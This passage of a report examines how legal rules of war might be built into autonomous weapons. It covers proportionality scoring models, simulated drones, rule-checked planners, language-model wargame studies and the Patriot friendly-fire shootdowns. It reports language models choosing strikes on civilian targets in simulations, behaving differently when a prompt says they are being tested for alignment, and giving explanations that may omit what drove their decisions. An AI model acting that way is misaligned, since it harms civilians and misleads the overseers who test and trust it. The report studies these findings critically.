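2. It removes those aimed at people or objects that the law protects from attack.
3. It predicts the possible results of each remaining option and how likely each result is.
4. It scores each result for military advantage and for civilian value. Civilian value covers civilians' lives, health and property, and falls as harm to them rises.
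5. It averages the scores, giving more weight to likelier results.

In symbols, the average for a value v, when the robot chooses option d in situation s, is:

ev<sub>v</sub>(s, d) = Σ<sub>r</sub> Pr(r | s, d) × v(r)

Here r is a possible result, Pr(r | s, d) is its probability and v(r) is its score. If destroying the enemy tank scores 10 for advantage and missing scores 0, a shot with an 80 per cent chance of destroying the tank and a 20 per cent chance of missing has an expected advantage of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

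The scores can come from a formula that uses facts such as the type of weapon and the number of people nearby. They can also come from a program that learns to score new results from a large set of imagined ones that people have scored. Zurek and colleagues call this scoring the main technical and moral difficulty of their model and consider the tests that follow much easier.

### The five tests

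Let A(d) be the expected advantage of option d, C(d) its expected civilian value, and e any other option. The robot may carry out d only if it passes all five tests:

- Choice of target: no other option gives the same advantage with a higher civilian value. There is no e for which A(e) = A(d) and C(e) > C(d).
- Proportionality: the advantage is no more than p times the civilian value, or A(d) ≤ p × C(d). The proportionality coefficient, p, is a number that people set in advance.
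- Least harm: no other option has a higher product of advantage and civilian value. For every e, A(d) × C(d) ≥ A(e) × C(e).
- Commander's goals: every value reaches the minimum g<sub>v</sub> that the commander has set for it, or ev<sub>v</sub>(d) ≥ g<sub>v</sub> for every v.
- Treaty limits: no feature of the attack, such as its type of ammunition, is on a list of forbidden features. If PAR(d) is the set of the attack's features and FPAR is the forbidden list, PAR(d) ∩ FPAR = ∅.

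If several options pass, the robot chooses the one with the greatest advantage. If none passes, it doesn't attack. It can repeat the process whenever new information arrives.

Since civilian value falls as harm rises, the product in the least-harm test amounts to advantage divided by harm. The test therefore selects the option with the highest ratio, which can be one that harms more people but gains much more advantage. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers defend this reading in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*. They argue that the law requires only feasible precautions, so a commander need not accept a safer method that gives up too much advantage.

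### An error in the proportionality test

An independent check with invented numbers shows that the proportionality test doesn't do what the law requires. If civilian value is exactly 1 divided by harm and p is 10, an attack passes when its advantage is less than 10 divided by its harm. An attack with an advantage of 8 and a harm of 1 passes, but the same attack with an advantage of 12 fails, because the limit is 10. An attack with an advantage of 1 and a harm of 8 passes, because its limit is 1.25, even though it does far more harm for far less advantage than the attack that failed.

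If C is 1 divided by harm, then A ≤ p × C is the same as A × harm ≤ p. So the test limits the product of advantage and harm, when it should limit harm relative to advantage.

Reversing the inequality doesn't help. The product would then have to be at least p, so an attack with an advantage of 1 could fail with a harm of 8 and pass with a harm of 12. The rule harm ≤ k × advantage works, where k is the most harm people will accept for each unit of advantage. The table uses k = 2.

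| Advantage | Harm | Printed test, p = 10 | Inequality turned round | Harm ≤ 2 × advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 12 | 1 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 1 | 8 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 1 | 12 | Fail | Pass | Fail |

This is unlikely to be a misprint. *An Agent-based Approach to the Governance of Complex Cyber-Infrastructures* (Mohajeri Parizi, 2024), a doctoral thesis that builds on the same model, repeats the inequality, describes it in words in the same direction and defines civilian value as 1 divided by harm. But Kwik and colleagues had written the test as harm divided by advantage ≤ p, which is equivalent to the form that works. The researchers probably introduced the error when they replaced harm with civilian value, which falls as harm rises, but kept the same form of comparison.

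The main fault remains however civilian value is defined. Civilian value is fixed for any given amount of harm, so extra military advantage can only turn a pass into a fail.

Averaging causes a smaller problem. Suppose an attack is equally likely to cause a harm of 1 or 9. The average harm is 5, but the model averages the civilian values, 1 and 1/9. The result is about 0.56, the same value as an attack sure to cause a harm of 1.8, so the model gives too little weight to the worse outcome. Averaging the harm itself, and then comparing it with k times the expected advantage, would avoid this. *Values, Proportionality, and Uncertainty in Military Autonomous Devices* (2024) returns to the general question of how to combine uncertainty with the scoring.

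All of this counts somewhat in favour of explicit tests, because an error in an inequality is easy to find by hand and quick to correct. The same error would be much harder to spot inside a trained network.

### Unlawful options in the least-harm test

The least-harm test uses the right ratio but compares an option with the wrong set of alternatives. Step 2 removes attacks on protected targets, but the comparison still includes attacks that fail the proportionality, goals or treaty tests. Zurek and colleagues intend the tests to run in parallel, so no test removes options before the others run.

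Suppose the robot tank has three ways to stop the enemy tank. One is a laser designed to blind the crew permanently, a kind of weapon that a 1995 treaty bans. The scores are again invented.

| Option | Advantage | Harm | Advantage ÷ harm | Treaty limits | Least harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding laser | 6 | 0.5 | 12 | Fail | Pass |
| Guided missile | 8 | 1 | 8 | Pass | Fail |
| Tank gun | 9 | 3 | 3 | Pass | Fail |

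The laser has the best ratio, so it alone passes the least-harm test, but it fails the treaty test. The robot also rejects the missile, the best lawful option, because the laser scored higher. No option passes every test, so the robot holds fire.

A useless option can have the same effect. A warning shot into an empty field might score 0.1 for advantage and 0.001 for harm, a ratio of 100. It would outrank every real attack and then fail to meet the commander's goals. If the harm were zero, the ratio would be undefined, though Kwik and colleagues say the machine can skip both proportionality and least harm when an attack endangers no civilians.

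These errors make the robot hold fire when it could lawfully shoot. That is safer for the villagers but less safe for any infantry the robot is covering, and operators who see it refuse obviously lawful shots may stop trusting its refusals. The fix is to apply the other legal tests and the commander's goals first, and then compare only the options that pass. The robot would then choose the missile. The choice-of-target test needs the same change, since an unlawful option with equal advantage and less harm can also eliminate a lawful one.

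### The simulated drones

The researchers tested part of the model in *Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (2022). Mohajeri Parizi, who programmed the experiment, refined and extended it in his thesis, which gives the full figures.

In the scenario, an army is trying to capture a city, and the defenders are tracking its troops with the city's smart sensors. The attackers send drones to cut the flow of data in each district by destroying a data centre or relay station there. Each drone can attack any of three sites with a light or a heavy missile, so it has six options. Light missiles have little effect on a target inside a building. The scenario treats the risk of missing a target or misidentifying anyone as negligible.

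One program acts as the drone and picks the attack. A separate "normative advisor" holds the legal rules and reports to the drone program which options those rules allow. The ethical governor is similarly separate from the software that proposes an attack. Mohajeri Parizi first wrote the advisor's rules in eFLINT, a language for legal norms, but that version ran too slowly, so he rewrote them in the logic programming language Prolog.

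The experiment covered choice of target, proportionality and least harm, with p set at 1. Each option came with ready-made scores for advantage and civilian value, based on the expected deaths and damage plus a small random adjustment. The results in the four districts were:

- District A: one option passed, a light missile at a relay station in a field. The expected cost was two civilian lives.
- District B: no option passed.
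- District C: one option passed, again a light missile at a relay station in a field, at a cost of two civilian lives. The advisor rejected a heavy missile that would have killed the enemy president and 50 soldiers, along with 150 civilians.
- District D: two options passed, and the drone took the one with the greater advantage.

Mohajeri Parizi judges these results correct, and most of them look reasonable as final choices, but the results of the separate tests look worse. In District A, firing a light missile at the data centre would have killed four civilians and achieved almost nothing. This option passed the proportionality test because its advantage of 0.05 was below its civilian value of 0.5. Firing a heavy missile at a rooftop relay station would have killed six civilians and disabled the station. That option failed because its advantage of 0.5 was above its civilian value of 0.4.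 The least-harm test rejected the strike on the data centre, and the drone would in any case have preferred to fire a light missile at the field station, which offered a greater advantage.

The least-harm test and the preference for greater advantage kept the error from affecting the drone's choices in the experiment. If the advisor had used a corrected test, such as requiring advantage times civilian value to reach 0.3, the drone would have made the same choice in every district. But the two rules give no protection when the robot has only one option, since a single option always passes the least-harm test and has no alternative with a greater advantage. An attack with an advantage of 1 and a harm of 8 would then go ahead, unless it fell below one of the commander's minimums.

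The comparison problem occurs in District B. A light missile strike on a relay station in a building passed the proportionality test but failed the least-harm test because a different attack had a better ratio, even though that attack had itself failed the proportionality test. Rejecting the missile made little difference, as it would have had almost no effect.

District D is more troubling. The drone could have cut the district's data with either of two attacks, and it chose one that would kill five enemy soldiers and four civilians over one that would kill one civilian and no soldiers. The two attacks tied exactly on the least-harm test, and their advantages were 0.6 and 0.5. Under the law, an attacker who can choose between targets offering a "similar" advantage must choose the one that endangers civilians least. Kwik and colleagues had used an "approximately equal" sign for that test,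 but the later formula requires exact equality, so 0.6 and 0.5 count as different. If a lawyer judged them similar, the drone would have to choose the other attack, which would kill three fewer civilians.

The experiment shows that a computer can apply such tests to a list of scores. It provides little evidence about p, which never changed. The printed Prolog code multiplies civilian value by p but then compares the advantage with the unmultiplied value, an error that has no effect when p is 1.

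### Whether advantage and civilian lives fit on one scale

Many lawyers would object to the model even if every formula were corrected. A draft resolution from a committee of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2022) holds that people judge proportionality by values and by how they interpret the situation, not by numbers or technical indicators. HCSS (2025), a policy note on military decision-support tools, warns that such tools may reduce proportionality to computation and push legal and ethical reasoning aside. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* traces quantification in targeting to the Vietnam War and argues that relying on it too heavily could make civilian harm seem normal.

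Taylor Woodcock, who has helped build such a model, shares these doubts. Asser Institute's *New Working Paper on Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under IHL* (2022) credits an earlier model for weighing harm against advantage to Woodcock, Zurek, van Engers and Magdalena Pacholska. In later work, described in Asser Institute's *The influence of AI decision support systems on legal assessments* (2023), Woodcock concludes that decision-support systems currently cannot make the contextual, qualitative judgements that proportionality needs.

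Zurek and colleagues accept that commanders don't think in numbers. Every commander would agree, they point out, that 5 civilian deaths are better than 10. But there is no agreed answer to whether a health worker's death is graver than a farmer's, or whether it is worse to destroy a museum full of art or a hotel with civilians inside. If the enemy's high command met in either building, reasonable commanders could disagree about attacking. The legal test is therefore what value a reasonable attacker in the same circumstances would give to the military advantage and to the civilian harm. A commander has to show what advantage and harm he expected and that his balance between them was not unreasonable. He doesn't have to state the exact weight he gave to each extra adjutant killed or waiter injured. On this argument, a machine needs weights within the reasonable range, and its designers might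 infer them from many past cases.

Human commanders have no single correct exchange rate between civilian lives and military advantage, which is a good reply to anyone who demands one from the model. *Technologies of Decision Support and Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law* suggests that the gap between human judgment and a formula is even narrower, since legal thinking about proportionality already builds on cost-benefit analysis. But the paper examines this development critically, so it gives the model's designers only limited support.

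The reply doesn't justify this particular arithmetic. Dividing advantage by harm requires annotators to agree on more than the order of the harms. Two annotators might agree that attack Y does more harm than attack X, but one scores the harms at 2 for X and 3 for Y, while the other scores them at 4 and 9. Neither set of scores is obviously unreasonable. If the advantages are 4 for X and 7 for Y, then Y has the better ratio under the first annotator's scores and X has the better ratio under the second's. A program trained on the average of their labels would apply a scale that neither of them used.

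A reasonable commander also judges each attack on its own facts, whereas p applies to every attack until someone changes it. The rejected strike in District C shows how much depends on numbers chosen beforehand. Whoever set the scores gave the president and his soldiers an advantage of 0.95 and the 150 civilians a value of 0.01, and multiplication then determined the result. Many people would agree with the refusal, but an argument for it would have to be about the president and the civilians, and the formula doesn't contain one.

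Zurek and colleagues offer two ways to supply the scores. A commander can judge the harm and advantage of each attack and leave the machine to apply the tests, or the machine can do the scoring with a formula or with what it learned from human labels. They regard automatic scoring as much more controversial and leave open whether annotators' indirect influence amounts to human control. If the commander does the scoring, the objection to numbers is much weaker, because a person still looks at the particular case. But the robot must then wait for its commander, and it was made autonomous partly so that it could act without a connection.

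### Mistakes about who is a lawful target

Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that the model assumes step 2 works, and that in practice this step would need sophisticated recognition of objects and situations. They include people hors de combat among those the step must protect.

If the recogniser fails to detect that the crew outside the village has surrendered, an unlawful shot stays on the list of options and also scores higher. In the simulation, enemy soldiers near a target add to the military advantage, and five of them typically raised it from 0.5 to 0.6. The robot would count the crew standing beside their tank in the same way. If the recogniser mistook a farmer for a soldier, the robot would leave the farmer out of the expected harm and add to the advantage instead.

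## Learned planners and language models under written rules

People wrote the decision procedures of both the ethical governor and the scoring model by hand. Machine learning could take over much of that work. One option is a learned planner, which predicts the results of its own actions while logical rules reject the unlawful ones. Another is a language model, software trained on huge amounts of text, which would read the orders and choose what to do. The planner's main test used a simulated robot arm and included no military tasks. The language models' main targeting test used an air war involving imaginary countries.

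### A planner that checks its predictions

Waldner and colleagues gave the simulated arm the job of pushing a nine-centimetre cube across a grid of nine cells to the cell opposite its start. The centre cell was normally off limits. The arm worked in a loop:

1. A camera takes a picture, and a neural network compresses it into a list of numbers.
2. The planner tries out many possible pushes, up to three in a row. A learned "world model" predicts how each push would change the numbers.
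3. Small programs called probes turn the predicted numbers into facts, such as which cell the cube would be in.
4. Defeasible rules determine which cells are forbidden, permitted or required.
5. The planner discards any push whose predicted result breaks a prohibition. It carries out the first push of the best remaining plan and starts again with a new picture.

The rules about the centre have the same form as rule set A for the pickup truck. A general rule forbids the centre, and a higher-ranking rule permits it when a sign is green. To turn the sign green, the cube must check in at a yellow cell, and this duty replaces the planner's goal until the cube gets there.

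If the cube crosses the centre before checking in, the sign turns red. One rule then requires the cube to be in the centre and another forbids it, and neither has priority. The system treats both entering and staying out as permitted, and a further rule stops the arm when both are permitted. A similar rule could make a robot tank hold fire when its orders about the barrier conflict with those about vehicles carrying children.

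Checking a shot's predicted results can catch harm that checking only the target would miss. In the case of the surrendering crew, a good world model would predict that a shell aimed at the tank would hit them, and a rule could reject the shot. But predicting explosions and how frightened people will behave is much harder than predicting where a cube will slide.

### How often the arm obeyed

Waldner and colleagues compared three versions of the planner, with 400 runs each. One ignored the rules and one discarded forbidden pushes. The third penalised violations, so it would cross the centre only if this brought the cube more than about 6.7 centimetres closer to the goal per violation. The table gives two measures of compliance with the rule about the centre.

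| Planner | Reached the goal | No part of the cube ever entered | Cube's midpoint never came to rest inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the rules | 99.8% | 11.3% | 35.2% |
| Puts a price on violations | 95.8% | 44.8% | 68.0% |
| Discards forbidden pushes | 66.2% | 65.5% | 97.8% |

The version that discarded forbidden pushes followed the rules much more closely, but it reached the goal less often because any violation turned the sign red and stopped it. The version that penalized violations shows why a ban should not be a penalty weighed against other goals. A robot tank built that way would fire on a surrendering crew whenever the target was valuable enough.

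The last two columns score the same runs, but the most compliant planner gets 65.5 per cent on one and 97.8 per cent on the other. The rule does not specify whether a cube is "in the centre" when any part of it is there or only when its midpoint is. "Inside the zone" is similarly ambiguous for a tank whose front half has crossed the line, and an engineer may choose one reading without telling the lawyer.

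Most of the remaining rule violations came from prediction errors. On a measure that covers all the rules, the planner that discarded forbidden pushes complied in 64.7 per cent of runs. It complied in 93 per cent when the simulator supplied exact positions in place of predicted ones. The predicted position was wrong by 3.1 centimetres on average, but one error in a hundred was 19 centimetres or more, which is wider than a cell. A rule requiring the cube to leave the centre took effect 129 times, and 68 of those times the cube wasn't in the centre.

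Keeping a margin of 4 centimetres around the cube raised obedience to 88.7 per cent and also helped the arm reach its goal. A robot tank could keep a similar margin around houses or the edge of its zone. A label such as "surrendering" has no equivalent distance, but a low confidence threshold for applying it serves much the same purpose.

The logic took 16.6 milliseconds per decision, but the planner took 12.5 seconds for each push. In that time, a pickup at 50 kilometres an hour would cover about 170 metres.

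The researchers also added a rule in the middle of a run, requiring the arm to return the cube to its starting cell. In 152 of 400 runs the cube was in the centre at that moment, and in 112 of these the rules had allowed it there until the change. The arm moved the cube out of the centre by the next step in 114 of the 152 cases. A commander could change a robot tank's orders in the same way, but a new order would not stop a shell that had already been fired.

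An older method applies the rules during training. Neufeld used a logic program to check a learning agent's actions and penalize the agent for any that the rules forbade. The agent played a version of Pac-Man in which eating ghosts raised the score but broke a duty of benevolence. It learned to leave the ghosts alone, regardless of the size of the penalty. For a weapon, checking each action during operation is safer, because training can't guarantee that the agent will follow the rules in situations it never encountered.

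### Language models choosing targets

Armies are mainly interested in language models for planning and advice. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists US defence contracts for such systems, including Thunderforge, a project to draft operation plans. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) expects armies to use more agents based on language models, but finds it unclear how far some of these uses have progressed in practice.

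Drinkall tested GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1, which newer models have since replaced. In each run, one model controlled all six imaginary nations over 14 days of an air war. Each day, every nation chose up to three of 30 possible actions. Fifteen of these were strikes, five each on military targets, "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, and civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Each model played 30 runs, set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

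| Model | Civilian strikes per run | Runs with at least one | Dual-use strikes per run | Chance of a civilian strike on each of the last five days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 | 66.7% | 17.43 | 47.3% |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | About 33% | 16.83 | 16.0% |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 | 16.7% | 14.77 | 12.7% |

A strike on a purely civilian target breaks the rule of distinction, while a strike on a dual-use target may be lawful, depending on the target's military value and the expected harm. LLaMA-3.1 clearly chose more civilian strikes than Gemini-2.5, but the difference between GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5 could be chance. The region made no clear difference to civilian strikes. All three models chose civilian strikes more often as the war went on. Across the models, the chance of a civilian strike on any given day rose from 2.5 per cent in the first four days to 25.3 per cent in the last five.

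To measure moral risk, Drinkall gave each dual-use or civilian target an expected number of deaths, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. Each number is the average of three especially deadly attacks on that kind of target since 2015, so the numbers are useful for comparing models but not for predicting casualties. LLaMA-3.1's choices averaged 28.4 expected deaths per strike and Gemini-2.5's averaged 17.6. Strikes on military targets had no death count, so the measure leaves out incidental harm around lawful targets, which the robot tank has to weigh near the village.

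These results are weak evidence of whether a language model would obey written orders, because the prompts contained neither rules of engagement nor the law of war. The prompts did include an instruction to act as if real lives were at stake, and the list described the refugee camp strike as "causing extensive civilian harm". Drinkall also accepts that offering so many strikes may have encouraged aggression.

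Knowing the rules may not be enough either. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) contains 519 multiple-choice questions based on US documents on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. GPT-4o shared the top score of 95.4 per cent, yet attacked civilian targets in about a third of Drinkall's runs. The two tests are very different, and some of the questions have nothing to do with combat, such as one about generals' financial disclosures. Still, a high exam score is weak evidence of how a model will choose targets.

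### Newer models and the law

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models early in 2026. Its method differed from Drinkall's, so we cannot tell from the two studies whether models have improved. It based 136 scenarios on real conflicts since 1945 and measured how often each model's recommendation stayed within the law. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92.0 per cent, GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85.0. Large open models scored between 75.6 and 82.2 per cent. Disproportionate force made up 38 per cent of all violations, and attacks on protected sites 27 per cent.

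Three of the language models under test, including the two with the highest scores, also marked the answers, using checklists written by military lawyers. On 27 scenarios, automated markers with checklists agreed with human experts 88.9 per cent of the time on average, while those that relied on their own legal judgement agreed 71.1 per cent of the time.

The small models matter most for a robot tank, because a vehicle that has lost its connection can use only models that fit on board. Three small models on a powerful laptop stayed within the law in 31.0 to 38.5 per cent of cases and took about half a minute per decision. Heavy compression cut the time to around 20 seconds, but the models then stayed within the law in only 7.5 to 14.5 per cent of cases.

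Every model had trouble with conflicting reports. Claude Opus 4.6's score for tactical quality fell from 0.84 to 0.48 when the researchers replaced 40 per cent of the information with contradictory reports. The models tended to pick one report and ignore the rest. Given the pickup that carried both a gun and a family, such a model might consider only the gun. Defeasible logic at least detects the conflict, and under rule set A the robot would hold fire.

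Models that refused more scenarios did not necessarily have better legal judgement. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4 per cent of the scenarios, more than twice as many as Claude Opus 4.6, but had a lower legal score on those it answered. The three leading commercial models all refused scenarios drawn from the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused equally violent scenarios from the former Soviet Union.

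### Exceptions, wording and reasons

A language model's main advantage is that it might notice an exception nobody wrote down. For example, if a clinic is missing from the robot's map, a villager might say over the radio that nurses have moved into the school, and a language model could connect this with the ban on attacking hospitals.

*Blind Refusal* (2026) measured something similar outside war, in cases where an exception to a rule was justified. Claude Sonnet 4.6 considered whether the rule should apply in 81.6 per cent of its answers, GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning in 54.5 per cent and Nemotron-3 Nano in 37.2 per cent. A model that considers an exception may not act on it. A model that can find good reasons to set a rule aside can also find bad ones, which is a serious risk when the rule protects prisoners.

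Logical rules have the clear advantage of always giving the same verdict on the same facts. A language model's answer can change because of a sentence that has nothing to do with the facts. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 current models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Each model saw 32 scenarios that varied facts such as whether civilian casualties were high or low. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's average fell.

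The sentence also changed which facts mattered most. The chance of success had the largest effect in 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian casualties had the largest effect in 12 when it was added. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support, not because they gave more to civilians. The experiment was about starting wars, not choosing targets, and the added sentence gave the models information instead of just rewording the prompt. But an army would have the same problem if a model behaved well only when the prompt revealed that it was being tested.

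Logical rules also give a more reliable account of how a verdict was reached. The arm's software logged every rule that took effect and the facts behind it, and these did produce the verdict. The log doesn't show why the planner chose one permitted push over another, or why a probe misidentified the cube's cell. In the simulator, the researchers could find such errors by comparing the log with the cube's true position, but that information isn't available on a battlefield.

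A language model writes its explanation the same way it writes any other text, and the explanation may not be a complete account of how the model decided. Chupilkin cites research by Turpin and colleagues in which models left out cues that had affected their answers. Still, the written reasoning seems to influence the decision, since Li and colleagues found that having models reason before answering raised their legal scores by an average of 3.8 percentage points.

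### Translating orders into formal rules

A mixed design would use the language model before the mission to translate the commander's orders into defeasible rules. A lawyer would check the rules, and the robot would carry only the approved ones. The model's slowness and sensitivity to wording would then matter much less, because a person would see its output before any weapon used it. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) compares language models on this kind of translation, using legal texts. Military orders may be harder to translate because they are short and written for trained soldiers.

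High accuracy on individual rules could be misleading. If a model translated 95 per cent of rules correctly and its mistakes were independent, it would translate a 30-rule card without error only about 21 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent accuracy, that would rise to about 74 per cent. Some mistakes also matter more than others, and omitting a priority such as "r4 > r2" would be among the worst.

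The lawyer would have trouble finding such mistakes by reading, since even rule sets A and B look much alike in ordinary English. A better check is to run the draft rules on concrete cases and show the lawyer the verdicts. The logic is fast enough to run thousands of cases, and the pickup with the family aboard would reveal the difference at once. But this works only if somebody thinks to include a case like it.

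The lawyer also needs to see how the engineers turned each conclusion into something the robot can measure. Waldner and colleagues recommend supplying every rule with the practical interpretation its drafters intended. The robot tank's approved file would then specify whether a vehicle is "inside the zone" when its front crosses the line or only when all of it has.

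## Testing, proof and accidents

Suppose a lawyer has approved the robot tank's rules, down to what "inside the zone" means. The robot could still kill the surrendering crew outside the village if the answer to any of these questions is no:

- Does the conclusion follow from the rules and the facts?
- Do the rules express what the commander meant?
- Are the facts true?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that software meets a written specification. It can prove whether a conclusion follows from the rules, and it helps somewhat in working out what the commander meant. It cannot establish facts on the battlefield, such as whether the men beside the tank have their hands up.

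### Proving a property of the village rules

One property worth proving is that the robot never derives a permission to fire on a surrendering crew. The rules for the two enemy tanks were r1 to r4, with r4 > r2. In symbols, for every possible set of facts, if +∂ surrendering holds, then +∂ P fire does not. The proof is short:

1. Assume that the system has proved "surrendering". Rule r4 is then applicable, and it forbids firing.
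2. No strict rule permits firing, so the system could derive a permission only from an applicable rule for firing that outranks r4.
3. The only rule for firing is r2, and r4 outranks it. The system therefore cannot derive a permission.

A program could also check every case. The rules depend on four facts ("enemy tank", "in zone", "crew outside" and "hands raised"), which make 16 combinations. The robot may fire in three of them, none of which includes both signs of surrender. Thirty facts would make more than a billion combinations, but the same proof would cover them all as long as nobody added another rule for firing.

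The property that the designer proves has to match the check that the robot makes before firing. Without the priority r4 > r2, the property is still true, but a robot that checks only for prohibitions would fire. For that robot, the designer has to prove that a surrender always produces a prohibition, and this proof fails without the priority.

Any change to the rules requires repeating the proof. For example, the commander might add a permission to fire on any tank whose turret is turning, and rank it above r4. A crew who climbed out while the turret was still moving would then lose their protection. Proof software would find the problem if somebody ran it again before the robot went out.

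In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) want regulators to require manufacturers to supply a specification, the software, and a proof that a computer can check. The robot would also keep a digitally signed log that nobody could alter unnoticed. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler would prefer that nobody develop such weapons at all.

Verification compares software with its specification, so it cannot find a mistake that is in both. A verified program would calculate the scoring model's backwards proportionality test exactly as specified. A robot using rule set B could be proved to fire only when its rules allow, and those rules would still permit fire on the family's pickup. A lawyer can catch some of these mistakes by writing down separate properties that the rules must satisfy, such as "no permission without proof of a military objective", which rule set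 B fails. This method only catches mistakes that violate a property someone has thought to include.

Even if the rules are proved correct, the robot can kill a surrendering crew when the facts it reasons from are wrong. A single confidence threshold of 0.80 keeps the label "hands raised, 0.55" from reaching the rules. The system then cannot prove "surrendering", so r2 permits the shot and the robot kills the crew. The theorem is still true, because it covers only crews that the system has classed as surrendering.

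### How errors accumulate

A permission to fire usually depends on several facts. Suppose it needs five: the vehicle is a tank, it belongs to the enemy, it is inside the zone, its crew are still fighting, and no villagers are close by. If the robot gets each fact right 95 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all five right about 77 per cent of the time (0.95<sup>5</sup>). Nearly a quarter of its permissions would then depend on at least one error. Some of those shots would still be lawful, for instance if the only error was about the edge of the zone. To get all five right 95 per cent of the time, the robot would have to get each one right about 99 per cent of the time.

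A confidence threshold hides this, because the system treats every label that scores above it as certain. The table assumes a threshold of 0.90, well-calibrated scores and independent errors.

| Scores of the five labels | Result | Chance that all five are right |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0.99 | May fire | 95% |
| All at 0.95 | May fire | 77% |
| All at 0.91 | May fire | 62% |
| Four at 0.99, one at 0.89 | Hold fire | 85% |

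The robot fires in the 62 per cent case and holds fire in the 85 per cent case. Its log would contain the same derivation for each of the first three rows.

A system could instead carry the probabilities through the derivation and apply one threshold to the conclusion. This would also stop it from discarding weak evidence of surrender. For the crew outside the village, the recogniser gave "enemy tank" 0.97, "person beside tank" 0.90 and "hands raised" 0.55. If the scores are independent, the chance of a surrender is 0.90 × 0.55, or about 50 per cent. The chance that this is an enemy tank whose crew are still fighting is then about 49 per cent, so a robot with a 95 per cent threshold would hold fire.

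The designer would have to supply more numbers, though. A defeasible rule such as "enemy tank ⇒ military objective" is only usually right, so it would need a probability too. The errors may also have a common cause, such as dust on the lens. If five facts are each right 95 per cent of the time, the chance that all are right ranges from 75 per cent, when the errors never coincide, to 95 per cent, when they always do. Somebody would still have to decide how sure the robot must be before it kills, but would at least be setting one threshold for the whole decision.

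### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The wartime record of the Patriot air-defence system is evidence about how engagement by rules works in practice. Its software classifies what the radar detects, and its crew decide whether to fire. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

On the night of 22 March, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many missiles of this kind available worldwide, and the Tornado matched them as it began its descent. The inquiry concluded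 that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

Identification failed on both sides. An aircraft's transponder identifies it as a friend by replying to a coded radio signal. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery could send the encrypted signal, but nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler one that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew had no direct link to headquarters and only a limited picture of the air traffic around them.

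The radar symbol showed the Patriot crew a missile coming straight at them. The inquiry found that they had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and that the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army Research Laboratory report, puts the decision time at under 10 seconds, while The Cove, an Australian Army website, counts three minutes from classification to destruction. FlightGlobal describes the operators as newly trained and watching up to 50 tracks.

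The crew had followed their rules of engagement. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators blamed the failed transponder and found no negligence by the crew. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including the rules of engagement, which weren't robust enough to stop a crew from mistaking a friendly aircraft for a missile and firing in self-defence.

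The second shootdown came on 2 April near Karbala. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes how one battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which also recorded it as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

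The reports were not independent, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. Both batteries were tracking the same aircraft with the same type of equipment, and the command centre was receiving reports from them. Confirmation of a robot tank's target by a second robot would be weaker evidence for the same reason if both used the same recogniser.

### Why the rules failed

In the Tornado case, the conclusion followed from the criteria, but the criteria were much broader than they needed to be, and one important piece of evidence was misleading. The software counted the lack of a transponder reply as a sign that the object was hostile, when in fact the transponder had failed. In this respect the criteria resembled the closed-world assumption and rule set B.

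The missiles that Patriot was there to stop were also very rare compared with friendly aircraft. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, counted nine engagements with ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights. It explained that with 60 Patriot units in the area, there could have been millions of chances to mistake a friend for a missile, so even a very unlikely failure could happen. Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is a very low rate, about one in 20,000, but American Patriot units fired on only 11 targets in all, so 18 per cent of their engagements were against friendly aircraft.

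Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had already shown the Army that the software misclassified objects. Developers did not fully fix the problem, and information about it never reached crew training. Everyone assumed that operators would make up for the software's mistakes, but no test had checked this. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that called the share of aircraft positively identified in past exercises "too low". The Defense Science Board was puzzled that such a well-known weakness had never gained enough support to be properly fixed.

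The shootdowns also show that human approval may add little. Patriot crews learned to react quickly and trust the system, and those involved in the Tornado shootdown had little independent information with which to question it. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, with changes to the software, displays and training. Hawley's team later watched a test of upgraded software and found that friendly-fire incidents were still far too common, partly because the crews' training had gone badly.

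### Air defence and ground combat
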